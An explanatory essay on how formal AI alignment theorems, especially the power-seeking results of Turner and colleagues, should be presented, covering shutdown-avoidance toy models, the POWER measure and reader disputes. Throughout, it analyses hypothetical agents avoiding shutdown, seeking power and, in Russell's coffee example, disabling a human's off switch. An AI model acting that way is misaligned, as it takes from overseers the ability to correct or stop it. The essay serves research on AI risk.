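# Presenting formal AI alignment results as existence proofs rather than predictions about trained systems

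## What formal alignment results are and why their presentation matters

AI alignment studies how to make artificial intelligence systems behave as their designers want. Its arguments about risk were mostly first made in ordinary language, and since the mid-2010s researchers have restated some of them as mathematics. A formal alignment result is a theorem, with stated assumptions, about whether or when an AI system would behave as its designers want. Researchers usually intend the theorem to support an informal, ordinary-language argument or make it precise.

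A formal alignment theorem can be correct and still have little bearing on the systems companies train, because those systems may not meet its assumptions. The wording of the claim then strongly affects what readers conclude.

### A theorem about a shutdown square

A robot starts in the middle of a three-by-three grid. At each step it stays put or moves one square up, down, left or right. One corner is a shutdown square, which the robot can never leave once it enters. Each square has a different number, and at each step the robot collects the number of the square it is on.

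The grid is a small Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning. It has a set of states, a set of actions, and a rule for how actions change the state. The reward function assigns a number to each square, and a policy is a rule that picks an action in each square. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) uses the same elements and also treats shutdown as a terminal state, meaning a state that no action can leave.

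If the robot passes through squares s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, its policy earns

R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

where R gives the reward and the discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. An optimal policy earns the most reward possible. As γ approaches 1 only the long-run average matters, and the grid theorem assumes that far-sighted case.

To get the highest average, the robot must walk to the square with the highest number and stay there. From the middle it can reach every other square without crossing the shutdown corner, so an optimal policy enters that corner only if it has the highest number. Any nine different numbers can be assigned to the squares in 362,880 ways, and the shutdown corner gets the highest number in 40,320 of them. In the other 322,560, or eight-ninths, every optimal policy avoids shutdown permanently.

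The grid and its rules are the model. The assumptions are that the robot follows an optimal policy, that only the long-run average reward counts, and that every dealing counts equally. The conclusion is the eight-ninths figure, which depends on these assumptions. If the robot starts on an edge square beside the shutdown corner and only the next step's reward counts, it has four squares to choose from, and shutdown is the best first move in a quarter of the dealings, up from a ninth. If the designers pick the numbers themselves, they can put the highest one on the shutdown corner, and the eight-ninths figure no longer applies to what they build. Turner and colleagues acknowledge a version of this point when they note that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, though doing so may be hard.

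### Optimal policies and trained policies

Optimality is the assumption that causes the most trouble. Reinforcement learning scores an agent's actions with numerical rewards and shifts its policy toward whatever scored well. Because training is finite, the policy it reaches may not be optimal. Turner and colleagues state that their results apply only to optimal policies in finite Markov decision processes, and that in complex environments "even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal". They still expect the main conclusions to carry over. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), explains that optimal policies serve as a formal stand-in for "highly intelligent agents", and a later chapter extends the theory to learned policies.

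A trained policy can also differ in kind from the optimal one, by pursuing something other than reward. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026), which invites mathematicians to join the field, describes an experiment by Langosco and colleagues with a video game in which the coin was always at the right end of the level during training. The agent learned to move right, and it ignored the coin when it was placed elsewhere. In another of their environments, described in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022), agents earned reward for opening boxes and needed one key per box. Keys were scarce in training, and when they became plentiful, the agents competently collected far more than they could use.

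The same thing could happen on the grid. Suppose that during training the highest number is always in the top right corner and the shutdown square is always in the bottom left. A policy of "go up and right" would fit this training perfectly. If the shutdown square is then moved to the top right, a robot that learned this policy will walk into it, even though an optimal policy for the new reward function might avoid it. The theorem is still true, but it doesn't apply to this robot.

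Predicting what trained systems will probably do requires a premise beyond the theorem, called a bridging assumption. One example is that capable trained policies resemble optimal ones where shutdown is concerned. Few of these assumptions have been proved so far. Levine lists as an open problem how likely a trained two-layer network is to follow "move right" rather than "go to the coin" in a one-dimensional version of the coin game. A theorem gives the answer for linear policies, but the question was open in September 2026 for networks of finite width, even those only two units wide.

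### Why researchers bring theorems to machine learning audiences

The grid is a toy version of an older informal argument. Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that almost all advanced AI systems would tend to protect themselves, protect their goals from modification and acquire resources. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, called the general idea instrumental convergence, meaning that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue some of the same intermediate goals because those goals help with almost any final goal. A goal that extends into the future is enough to give an agent a reason to stay running, even if it does not value its own survival.

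Many machine learning researchers found this argument unconvincing. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, reduced it to the point that a chess program cannot play good chess while switched off, and complained that very smart people still disputed it "vociferously". A common objection was that the argument anthropomorphized machines by attributing human ambition to them.

A public exchange from 2019, preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, shows why a proof seemed like the right reply to skeptics of AI takeover. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, and the neuroscientist Tony Zador had written that fears of a takeover confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate. Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, answered with a toy Markov decision process in which an agent is rewarded only for fetching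 coffee, a human has some small chance of switching the agent off, and a button disables the human. The optimal policy is to press the button, even though the model includes no survival instinct or other emotion. Russell called the result "a simple mathematical observation". Turner and colleagues use their theorems for the same purpose, tracing power-seeking to symmetries in the environment rather than to a human-like psychology.

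Russell's calculation did not end the dispute. LeCun didn't challenge it, but replied that nobody would be foolish enough to build such a machine without safeguards. Zador doubted that disabling humans would be optimal in more than a tiny fraction of realistic scenarios. When Russell compared this to denying that 2 + 2 = 4, Zador replied that if someone asked for two numbers that add up to 4, 642 and −638 would be a solution, but hardly a natural one.

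Formal statements can also pin down what people disagree about. In *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence*, Alexander Turner (writing as TurnTrout) found that none of the participants had noticed the question they should have been debating, which was how probable it is that seeking power is optimal, or that training produces it, given the environment and one's beliefs about the agent's objective. An author who has to write down a model and a way of counting reward functions cannot leave that question vague.

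Ngo and colleagues observe that most earlier writing on alignment risk relied on abstract concepts with no grounding in modern machine learning, which left readers unsure whether any of it applied. A theorem about Markov decision processes at least uses a model that reinforcement learning researchers already know. Ngo and colleagues instead tie informal arguments to findings about deep learning. They defend reasoning about risks before formalizing them by arguing that nobody can yet formally verify what a neural network will do, and that new behaviors can appear with little warning.

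All this rests on an expectation that machine learning researchers trust a proof more than an argument in prose. The 2019 debate only partly supports that expectation, because LeCun and Zador did not challenge the mathematics but disputed whether it applied.

### Formal safety work in 2026

Research on shutdown and power is now a small part of the formal literature. Levine sorts current work by mathematical field, and the theorems in that work vary a great deal in how directly they apply to trained systems.

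The best-known formal alignment result from logic and game theory concerns FairBot, a program that plays a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma and cooperates exactly when it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Löb's theorem, a relative of Gödel's incompleteness theorems, shows that two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. FairBot also never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. Levine calls the result a "proof of concept". The original FairBot searches through proofs of unlimited length, and how much searching a practical version would need is still an open problem.

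Researchers in probability study what an agent is. Levine starts with the coherence theorems, which derive goal-directed behavior from consistency conditions, though their relevance to AI is disputed. Levine then discusses a result by Richens and Everitt about an agent that performs close to optimally while experimenters alter its environment in many different ways. One can reconstruct an approximate causal model of that environment from the agent's choices alone. The agent does not have to be exactly optimal, since the error in the reconstruction shrinks as its performance improves. The theorem does not establish how the agent represents the model internally.

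Some results use algebra to study networks that learn to multiply elements of a finite group. Levine distinguishes the theorem that the learned algorithm gives correct answers from the experimental finding that trained networks use it. Singular learning theory uses geometry to describe exactly which solutions an idealized Bayesian learner favors, but it is unsettled whether gradient descent, the method engineers use, favors the same ones. Some papers are much narrower, such as Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy's *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, which builds on one simple example in which a reward function mixes what a person wants for its own sake with what they want only as a means.

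Proofs can also contain mistakes. In 2026 an AI system auditing open problems for Levine found a gap in Andrew Critch's published proof of a bounded version of Löb's theorem, on which the more practical FairBots depend. Critch corrected the hypothesis, and researchers have since proved a version of the theorem in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Computer checking can settle whether a conclusion follows from its assumptions, but most criticism of alignment theorems is about whether trained systems satisfy those assumptions, which it can't settle.

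### How a blow to the theorem reaches the argument

When a theorem makes an informal argument more credible, readers come to see the two as the same thing. The following exchange is invented, but each part of it has a counterpart in real disputes.

1. An author argues in prose that a capable AI system with almost any goal would have a reason to avoid shutdown. A critic from machine learning replies that this is speculation.
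2. The author comes back with the grid theorem: in eight-ninths of all dealings, the optimal policy avoids the shutdown square.
3. The critic points out that engineers train networks and do not compute optimal policies, then trains a network on the grid and shows it walking into the shutdown square.
4. The critic concludes that the worry about AI systems avoiding shutdown has turned out to be wrong, and much of the audience agrees.

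The critic has shown that the theorem does not cover trained networks, but that is not enough to establish the conclusion about shutdown in general. Treating the failure of one formalization as a disproof of the informal argument behind it overgeneralizes the refutation.

Suppose a listener gave the informal argument a 20 percent chance of being right, then raised that to 40 percent because of the theorem. On learning that the theorem does not bear on trained networks, the listener should return to about 20 percent. A listener who drops to 5 percent has mistaken the loss of a supporting reason for a reason against the argument. The author helped cause this error by not mentioning the bridging assumption when using the theorem to support the increase from 20 to 40 percent.

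Sometimes a criticism of a theorem also legitimately applies to the informal argument behind it. Bostrom's reasoning covers agents that pursue some goal with foresight, whether or not the goal is reward. If the critic's network is following a fixed habit of moving up and right, it has no such goal, and its walk into the shutdown square is weak evidence about systems that plan. But a finding that training never produces planning toward goals would seriously undermine both the informal argument and the theorem. A long run of attempts to formalize the argument that all needed unrealistic assumptions would also be some evidence against it.

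An informal idea can also be formalized in several ways. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) replaces Turner's endless processes with finite decision trees and arbitrary preferences over final outcomes. Its author finds something "importantly right" in the idea that many goals favor power, but expects such results to predict behavior better where agents have a chance at near-absolute power. An objection that depends on endless time horizons would not apply to this version.

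Critics of the power-seeking theorems question how far they bear on existential risk from AI, as Thorstad does in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*. Some of the sharpest criticism has come from the theorems' own author, Turner. In May 2023, Turner added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, a post presenting the early results, calling the post "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". Turner objected to the post's unrealistic picture of what reward functions do in training, and referred readers to follow-up work that no longer relies on optimal policies.

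### Four modest ways to present a theorem

The most cautious claim an author can make from the grid is an existence proof, a demonstration that something can happen in at least one case, with no implication about how often it happens. In practice authors have four main ways of keeping a theorem's claim modest:

- The author can add a scope statement, a sentence saying which systems and conditions the theorem covers and which it does not.
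- The author can present the theorem as a tendency claim, which holds for most members of a stated class under a stated way of counting them, as with the eight-ninths of dealings.
- The author can offer it as an intuition pump, a simplified case meant to guide thinking about a question without settling it.
- The author can pair it with a model organism, an AI model that researchers deliberately train or prompt to show the failure in question so that they can study it.

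One test of each wording is whether the theorem keeps its credibility with machine learning researchers, since that credibility was much of the reason for proving it. The other is whether overgeneralized refutations stop, or whether critics and audiences go on treating the theorem as the whole case. A wording could pass one test and fail the other. For example, a claim so weak that no finding about trained networks could contradict it may also be too weak to change anyone's mind.

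## Working out what kind of claim a theorem makes

An author who wants to present a theorem modestly must first know what it claims. A good way to find out is to write the statement with its quantifiers in order ("for every environment", "there is a reward function", "for at least half of the cases") and then ask what it would take to disprove it. Most formal alignment results take one of four logical forms.

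### Four logical forms

The shutdown grid supports a claim of each form.

| Form | Version for the grid | What would refute it | Missing bridging assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence: at least one case has the property | Some dealing of the numbers makes every optimal policy avoid shutdown | A proof that no dealing does | Training produces something like the case in the proof |
| Tendency: most members of a class have the property | Eight-ninths of dealings make every optimal policy avoid shutdown | A correct count that comes out lower | Training picks from the class roughly as the count weights it, and trained systems act like the policies in the count |
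| Impossibility: no method works in every case | Nobody who sees the grid but not the numbers can predict, for every dealing, whether an optimal robot enters shutdown | One method that works for every dealing | The cases that defeat the method come up in practice |
| Conditional guarantee: if these conditions hold, the system is safe | If the robot follows an optimal policy and the shutdown corner has the highest number, the robot enters it | One robot that meets both conditions and stays out | The trained system meets the conditions |

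An existence proof implies the least about a trained system, because it only defeats the argument that the behavior is impossible in principle. Russell's coffee-fetching machine is an example. It left open Zador's question of how often realistic machines would disable their off switches, so Russell's result would stand even if a thousand trained robots all allowed themselves to be shut down.

A tendency claim can also be true despite individual exceptions, which critics often raise. Turner and colleagues discuss this using an eleven-square world from a standard AI textbook, where the usual reward function makes it optimal to avoid a certain square. A skeptic could choose a reward function that makes the same square the best place to be, and conclude that avoiding it just reflects an arbitrary choice of reward function. But if the squares' rewards are independent draws from any one continuous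 distribution, ten-elevenths of reward functions have far-sighted optimal policies that avoid the square, and the skeptic's example belongs to the other eleventh. A critic can also reject the class because nobody builds systems with randomly drawn rewards. That objection challenges the theorem's relevance but leaves it true. The theorem implies only that if a trained system's goal were a random draw from the class, and if the system pursued that goal optimally, it would probably have the property.

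Readers tend to take impossibility results too pessimistically. Alan Turing proved that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually halt, yet programmers routinely prove that particular programs halt. The paper by Turner and colleagues similarly proves that no test based only on the map of states and moves can determine, for every distribution of rewards, which of two actions is optimal for more reward functions. The proof needs just one environment, in which two actions are optimal equally often under one distribution but not under another. The paper then gives conditions under which the map is enough to determine which action is optimal more often.

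Only a conditional guarantee can imply something definite about a particular trained system, and only after someone has checked that the system meets the conditions. The theorem that FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it is a guarantee of this kind. A program that resembles FairBot but skips the proof search might well cooperate with a defector without contradicting the theorem.

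A paper can contain theorems of several of these forms, so the author has to classify each one separately. The power-seeking theorems show why this takes some care.

### POWER and the candy example

The post *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* illustrates its theory with a simple example. An agent can choose candy, a chocolate bar or a hug with a friend, and then stays with its choice forever. The observer does not know the agent's reward function, and treats each state's reward as a random number drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1.

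In everyday use, power often means the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever they are. Turner and colleagues turn this into a quantity they write in capitals, POWER, which is average optimal value: how well an agent starting from a given state could do, averaged over the reward functions it might have. For a state s and discount rate γ,

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V\*(s, γ) is the highest total discounted reward an agent with reward function R can collect from s onward, and E is the average over reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent collects that reward whatever it does next. The factor (1 − γ)/γ converts a total over all future steps into an average per step, so POWER stays between 0 and 1.

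In the candy example, an optimal agent goes to whichever of the three states has the highest reward and collects that reward at every later step. The POWER of the start state is therefore the average of the highest of three random numbers. All three numbers lie below x with probability x³, so this average is the integral of 1 − x³ from 0 to 1, which is 3/4. With n options the same calculation gives n/(n + 1), which is 1/2 for an agent with no choice and approaches 1 as the number of options grows.

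The next version of the example adds a delay. At the start, the agent can take the candy or move to a "wait" state, from which it can go to the chocolate or the hug. The wait state has a random reward of its own. An agent that takes the candy has no further choices, so its POWER drops to 1/2. An agent that waits still has two options and a POWER of 2/3. By definition, one action seeks more POWER than another if it leads to a state with more POWER on average, so waiting seeks more POWER than taking the candy.

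Whether waiting is optimal is a separate question, and the answer depends on how much the agent cares about the future. Taking the candy is optimal when

R(candy) ≥ (1 − γ)R(wait) + γ × max(R(chocolate), R(hug))

A number drawn uniformly from 0 to 1 is at least w with probability 1 − w. The right-hand side has mean (1 − γ)/2 + 2γ/3, so taking the candy is optimal for (3 − γ)/6 of reward functions and waiting for (3 + γ)/6. When γ is close to 0, the agent is mainly comparing the candy with the wait state, and the split is nearly even. When γ = 1, only the final state counts. Candy, chocolate and hug are equally likely to have the highest reward, and two of them lie beyond the wait state, so waiting is optimal for 2/3 of reward functions.

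The figure 2/3 has now appeared as both the POWER of the wait state and the share of reward functions that make waiting optimal. An author writing up this theorem has to distinguish the two quantities, because the theorem is that, under certain conditions, the action that keeps more POWER is also optimal for more reward functions.

The claim also concerns a single decision. Even inside the model, optimal agents do not always accumulate power. An agent that waits gives up its remaining options one step later, when it takes the chocolate or the hug. At a junction with six end states ahead, a far-sighted agent would keep the most POWER by standing still forever, but that is rarely optimal, because the agent can get the reward of a good end state only by going there.

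### When most goals favor fewer options

Another environment in the same post shows that POWER and optimality can favor different actions. An agent at a crossroads can go up to a glade and stay there, or right to an oasis. The only path from the oasis leads to a rock, where the agent chooses between mountains and a house and stays at whichever it picks. Only going right leaves the agent a later choice, so any reasonable measure of power ranks it higher.

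This time the rewards follow the distribution F(x) = x², which means that a state's reward is at most x with probability x². High rewards are more common than low ones, and the average is 2/3. The discount rate is 0.12, so the agent cares little about the future. Going up is optimal when

R(glade) ≥ (1 − γ)R(oasis) + (1 − γ)γR(rock) + γ² × max(R(mountains), R(house))

At this discount rate, the three terms on the right have weights of about 0.88, 0.11 and 0.01. The choice between mountains and house therefore hardly matters, and the agent is roughly comparing one random reward with a blend of two others. A few very low rewards pull the average down to 2/3, so a single reward exceeds 2/3 more than half the time. A blend tends to stay closer to 2/3, so the agent prefers the glade slightly more than half the time.

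The post and an early version of the paper both mistakenly report that going up is optimal for about 91 percent of reward functions. Under F(x) = x², a random reward is at least w with probability 1 − w², and averaging this over the right-hand side of the inequality gives about 51 percent. Whatever the discount rate, the right-hand side averages at least 2/3, so its square averages at least 4/9 and the share is at most 5/9, or about 56 percent.

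The counterexample is still valid because it supports an existence claim, that in some environment the action with less POWER is optimal for more reward functions. Any share of reward functions above one half is enough for that. If the post had made a numerical claim about a tendency, such as "nine in ten goals favor the glade", the error would have made that claim false.

Another case needs neither the unusual distribution nor the short-sighted agent. In *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, Turner credits Rohin Shah and Vanessa Kosoy with noticing a subtle problem in how an earlier post had interpreted the theorem. Suppose a person can go to college and then choose between two careers, or go to trade school for a third career, with college still available afterward. Trade school keeps all three careers open, which gives it a POWER of 3/4 if the person is far-sighted,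 while college keeps only two open and has a POWER of 2/3. But if each career is equally likely to be the best one, the person should go straight to college two-thirds of the time, because trade school would only delay a college career. An appendix by Turner and colleagues describes an environment with the same structure, where the action with less POWER is twice as likely to be optimal.

### What "most" counts

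The crossroads example depends on the reward distribution, and so did the early theorems, which assumed that every state's reward was drawn independently from the same distribution. Later versions drop that assumption and count permutations instead. A permutation of a reward function rearranges its values among the states.

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he survives and can end up at a cherry or an apple. The choice has the same structure as candy against waiting. With values of 10, 5 and 0 for the three outcomes, there are six permutations:

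| Ghost | Cherry | Apple | Best outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Ghost |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Ghost |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Cherry |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Cherry |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Apple |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Apple |

Survival is optimal in four of the six permutations. Any three different numbers would give the same result, so it doesn't depend on assuming a probability distribution. In the formal definition, "most reward functions favor B over A" means that for every reward function, at least as many of its permutations strictly favor B as strictly favor A. This is weaker than the ordinary meaning of "most", because an even split satisfies it.

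The early theorems guaranteed only that minimum. Turner's *The More Power At Stake, The Stronger Instrumental Convergence Gets* gives a more general bound. If the larger set of options contains n separate copies of the smaller set, then at least n/(n + 1) of the permutations make something in the larger set optimal. Three copies, for example, guarantee at least three-quarters.

In one toy environment, a far-sighted agent can come to rest in a shutdown state or in any of three other states. Here n is 3, so at least three-quarters of the reward permutations favor avoiding shutdown. If a permutation makes shutdown strictly best, swapping shutdown's reward with that of each of the other three states produces three permutations that make avoiding shutdown strictly best. No two swaps produce the same permutation, even from different starting permutations, because the position of the highest reward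 identifies the swap, and undoing it recovers the original. So for every permutation that favors shutdown, at least three favor avoiding it. The same argument gives eight-ninths for the three-by-three grid, which has eight other squares.

These fractions depend on how the modeler divides the world into states. A reader of Turner's post pointed out that splitting the candy into two outcomes, but not the chocolate or the hug, changes the ratio. On the grid, splitting the shutdown corner into eight corners, each with its own number, would lower the share of dealings that avoid shutdown from eight-ninths to one half. Splitting every outcome into the same number of parts leaves the fractions unchanged.

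The count also includes reward functions that nobody would write. Designers usually build a reward from a few features, such as 5 points for a sword and 2 for a key, and most permutations of those rewards over individual game screens look like random noise. Turner and Tadepalli show that, in at least one case, the count can be made by permuting the values of the features instead. In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, they consider rewards that depend only on how many keys, swords, torches and amulets the player holds at the end. The first room contains only a key. If the player has enough time to fetch any of the items, at least three-quarters of the permutations of the four items' values make it optimal to leave the first room.

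Counting reward functions, even only sensible ones, does not predict which one a designer will choose. Turner told a reader of *The More Power At Stake, The Stronger Instrumental Convergence Gets* that he was not, for now, trying to predict which permutations people would specify. Some philosophers object to counting permutations at all.

### Why these theorems are not existence proofs

The main result is that in every finite environment with the required symmetry, and for every reward function, at least n/(n + 1) of that function's permutations favor the larger set of options. This is a universal claim about a tendency. Calling it an existence proof understates it considerably, because readers would think Turner and colleagues had found one environment in which one optimal agent avoids shutdown, which Russell's coffee example had already shown in a few lines.

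Calling the theorem an existence proof also misleads critics about what would disprove it. Finding a second environment that met the conditions, but in which most permutations favored shutdown, would refute the theorem but not an existence proof. The existence proofs in this literature are the counterexamples, such as the crossroads and the trade school, which show that seeking POWER is not always what most goals favor.

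The label doesn't clarify what the theorem implies about trained systems either. A machine learning researcher will probably take "an existence proof of power-seeking AI" to mean that someone has trained a system that seeks power. The theorem about optimal policies doesn't establish that even one trained network seeks power. Reaching that conclusion would require assuming that training gives a system the goal its reward function describes, and that the system then pursues that goal optimally or nearly so. Turner now rejects both assumptions. In a note at the top of the post on the three-quarters bound, Turner writes that the usual role of reward in training is to determine how the network's parameters change.

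Turner and Tadepalli replace optimality with a weaker condition, retargetability. Roughly, a decision procedure is retargetable if changing its inputs, such as the reward function, can redirect it from the smaller set of outcomes to the larger one. Many procedures meet this condition, including some far from optimal. For example, an agent that always picks the *worst* outcome for its reward function also avoids the ghost in four of the six permutations. Another of their examples is a simple learning algorithm that tries five actions over 100 trials and then settles on the one it rates highest. For at least four-fifths of the permutations, it is more likely to settle on one of four given actions than on the fifth.

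A bridging assumption is still needed, but now it concerns the training procedure. DQN, a reinforcement learning algorithm from 2015, explores too poorly to leave the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge* under any of the item-based rewards. The theorem does not apply to it because switching between those rewards cannot send it elsewhere. Turner and Tadepalli expect better training methods to be more retargetable, and they speculate that changing the reward would give a highly capable agent different internal goals. Experiments on trained systems could provide evidence against either premise without disproving the theorem.

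## Stating the limits of a theorem up front

A scope statement can go in a title, an abstract, an introduction, the theorem itself, a conclusion or a note added years later. Its placement matters because many readers stop at the abstract, and people who cite a paper often paraphrase only that. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* states its limits in most of these places, and Turner and his co-authors revised them over several versions, but readers still disagreed about what the paper appeared to claim.

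### The title and the abstract

The title already limits the claim in two ways. "Optimal policies" restricts it to policies that are optimal, and "tend to" allows exceptions. A reinforcement learning specialist will probably read both as technical terms. Someone outside the field may take "optimal policies" to mean well-built AI systems and "tend to" to mean how those systems usually behave. In the paper, "tend to" means that an action is optimal for most reward functions. The title omits the symmetries the environment must have, which would be hard to fit into any title.

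Turner and colleagues changed their abstract considerably between versions. In an early one, they offered conditions under which optimal policies tend to seek power, given "a class of neutral reward function distributions". "Neutral" meant the independent draws that the early theorems assumed. They explained in the discussion section that they could prove little of interest without this assumption, since a suitably tailored distribution can make any action the favored one. In the abstract of a later version, which counted permutations, they wrote that, for most prior beliefs about an agent's reward function, readers should expect optimal policies to seek power.

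In the published abstract, Turner and colleagues stopped telling readers what to expect and wrote instead that certain symmetries are sufficient for the tendency, and that these symmetries exist in many environments where the agent can be shut down or destroyed. This is the safest of the three wordings, because "expect" suggests a prediction and "most reward functions" only gives a count. But the abstract opens with speculation about what intelligent agents would have an incentive to do, and does not mention that trained agents may not follow optimal policies. Someone who reads only the abstract sees a worry about intelligent agents followed by a proof, and has to work out alone that the proof is about something narrower.

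The claim about shutdown also became weaker. In the early version, Turner and colleagues wrote that avoiding shutdown was favored in "any MDP representing a real-world task and containing a shutdown state". They advised readers who could not specify a model of their task to argue that every reasonable model would show the effect. By publication, "any" had become "many", and the abstract did not mention real-world tasks.

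### The introduction, an appendix and the conclusion

The introduction states the limits close to the paper's most ambitious sentence. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner's thesis, reprints the paper and presents it as "grounding the claim that highly intelligent agents will tend to seek power". The same introduction restricts the work to the theoretical consequences of optimal action in Markov decision processes. In the early version, Turner and colleagues added that they made no assumption about when power-seeking might become plausible in the real world. That disclaimer does little to prevent misreading, because a reader can accept that nobody knows when power-seeking AI will arrive and still believe that the theorem shows it will.

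The sentence about highly intelligent agents depends on a bridging assumption, which Turner and his co-authors state in a footnote to a later copy of the paper, preserved in Longterm Wiki's *Turner et al. formal results*. They assume that reward functions reasonably describe a trained agent's goals. They consider this roughly true in some cases, such as chess with a reward only for winning, and untrue in others. The footnote cites an argument that Turner made in 2022, so they must have added it after the paper's publication in 2021. It is the best placed of the paper's stated limits because it appears exactly where the argument needs the assumption, but older copies don't include it.

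An appendix contains another limit, which affects what "power" means for a real agent. Turner and colleagues point out that some policy would have the reader choose a winning lottery ticket, but it seems wrong to say the reader has the power to win the lottery. They then describe an environment in which an agent goes left or right and has an astronomical number of actions at each step. On the left, half the actions lead to one final state and half to another. On the right, one action leads to a third final state, another leads to a fourth, and all the rest lead to a fifth.

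Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. A far-sighted optimal agent then has a POWER of 3/4 on the right, where it can reach three final states, and 2/3 on the left, where it can reach two. A learner that explores at random will almost certainly never find the two rare actions on the right, which leaves it one option there, worth 1/2, and two on the left, still worth 2/3. The learner therefore seeks power by going left, whereas the optimal agent does so by going right. Readers who skip the appendix learn that trained agents may be suboptimal, but not that this can reverse which action counts as seeking power.

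In the early version's conclusion, Turner and colleagues wrote that they believed their results suggest "in general, reward functions are best optimized by seeking power". They immediately cautioned that learned policies are rarely optimal in realistic tasks, and that the results "do not mathematically *prove*" that hypothetical superintelligent agents will seek power. A later version adds that many real-world tasks are partially observable, meaning the agent cannot see the whole state of its environment.

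This denial is correct, but it doesn't concede much. Few machine learning researchers would expect a theorem to prove anything about a superintelligence, and the denial leaves open whether the theorem is strong evidence or hardly any. The discussion section has a more useful sentence, in which Turner and colleagues state that their theorems "have nothing to say" about whether designers could easily prevent power-seeking by rewarding good behavior. They add that they suspect it will be hard, but a reader can tell that this suspicion isn't part of the result.

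### Conditions that readers could not check

An author can give a theorem's exact scope in its formal statement, but that is the part of a paper the fewest readers can follow. In an online discussion of the paper's seventh version, a commenter counted about 19 non-trivial definitions. They asked Turner to describe, in reasonably simple terms, the environments that the main claim covers and to give a reason to care about them.

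In one of the commenter's examples, a car is on a one-way street with five places, the last of which is shutdown. At each place the car can stay or move on, but it can't go back. Staying always keeps the most options open. But a far-sighted car at the first place should stay only if that place has the highest reward of the five, so moving on is optimal for four-fifths of reward permutations. The share is three-quarters at the second place and two-thirds at the third. Most goals therefore favor giving up options, which looks like a counterexample to the abstract. Turner answered that the theory still gets the destination right, since most optimal cars never enter the shutdown state. With five places, only one permutation in five sends the car there.

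The commenter then asked which condition the street violated, and Turner gave a rule that the paper had not stated. One action tends to be optimal over another if the long-run outcomes still reachable after it include a relabeled copy of those reachable after the other, and the two sets of outcomes do not overlap. On the street they do overlap, because a car that waits can still drive on to every later place. Turner agreed that the paper needed to explain this better. He said it had focused on survival because what an agent can do while alive never overlaps with being dead, so the paper did not have to use its limited space on the details.

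Randomness caused a more serious problem. Turner and colleagues state in the early version that their results apply to stochastic environments of any finite size. But the theorem yields a conclusion only if one option's outcomes match another's after relabeling, including their probabilities. When Pac-Man dies, the game ends in one definite state. If a ghost moves at random and its position is part of the state, no particular final state is guaranteed when Pac-Man survives. Relabeling states does not change probabilities, so it cannot match the certain outcome of dying to the uncertain outcomes of surviving. The commenter concluded that the paper's claim about Pac-Man avoiding immediate death depends on the ghosts being predictable.

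The claim could still be true when the theorem doesn't apply. Suppose Pac-Man can die, or survive and finish at a cherry or an apple, and because of a random ghost, each fruit leads to one of two equally likely final states. The rewards of all five final states are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. For a far-sighted agent, dying is best only when its reward is higher than both the cherry's average reward and the apple's, which happens for 23/60 of reward functions. Survival is therefore still optimal for most reward functions, about 62 percent compared with 67 percent without the ghost, but showing this takes a calculation separate from the theorem. The commenter asked for an example that the theorem does cover and in which every transition is random. Turner's next reply dealt with a different objection, about a vase.

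In the paper, a robot crosses a room containing a vase, and optimal policies tend not to break the vase because breaking it leaves the robot fewer options. The commenter objected that most reward functions are either indifferent to the vase or favor breaking it. Swapping "intact" and "broken" in any reward function that protects the vase produces one that favors breaking it. Turner replied that he had underspecified the claim and had meant that most optimal agents will not break the vase *immediately*, since they can break it later.

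The commenter did not accept this version either, and a very simple model suggests why. The robot steps forward, either breaking the vase or leaving it intact, and it can still break an intact vase afterward. If it discounts the future at all, it should break the vase at once whenever the broken state has the higher reward, which is true for half of reward functions. An even split satisfies the formal definition of "most", but few people would call it a tendency to avoid breaking vases. Turner's claim is better supported if an intact vase has another use. If the vase can also hold flowers, the robot has a third state to end in, and only about a third of reward functions favor breaking the vase at once when the robot is far-sighted.

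Turner compared asking why anyone should care about this class of environments to asking someone why they bought a hammer they now use regularly. He could almost always use the theorems to reason about a new environment he imagined. That is a good reason for him to keep using them, but it doesn't help a reader who needs to know whether the theorems cover a particular case. Stating the rule about overlap would help that reader and would take only two sentences.

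### The dispute over hedging

The commenter advised against citing the paper as a formal proof of a core alignment argument. Turner objected that neither the post under discussion nor the paper was presented as one, and pointed to the paper's limitations section and conclusion. The commenter had found the caution in the conclusion but no limitations section, and thought the title could still suggest that the paper proves a core argument for existential risk from AI. Turner explained that he had meant the "future work" part of the discussion. The commenter had looked for the limitations and missed some of them because they were under that heading.

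The commenter also mentioned an influential critic of AI safety arguments who seemed to have understood an earlier version of the paper as formalizing instrumental convergence. Turner replied that the paper had changed since then, and that he had discussed the newer results and their limits with that critic. The earlier version gave some grounds for this interpretation, because in it Turner and colleagues wrote that their measure of how likely an action is to be optimal "formalizes the intuition" behind Bostrom's thesis.

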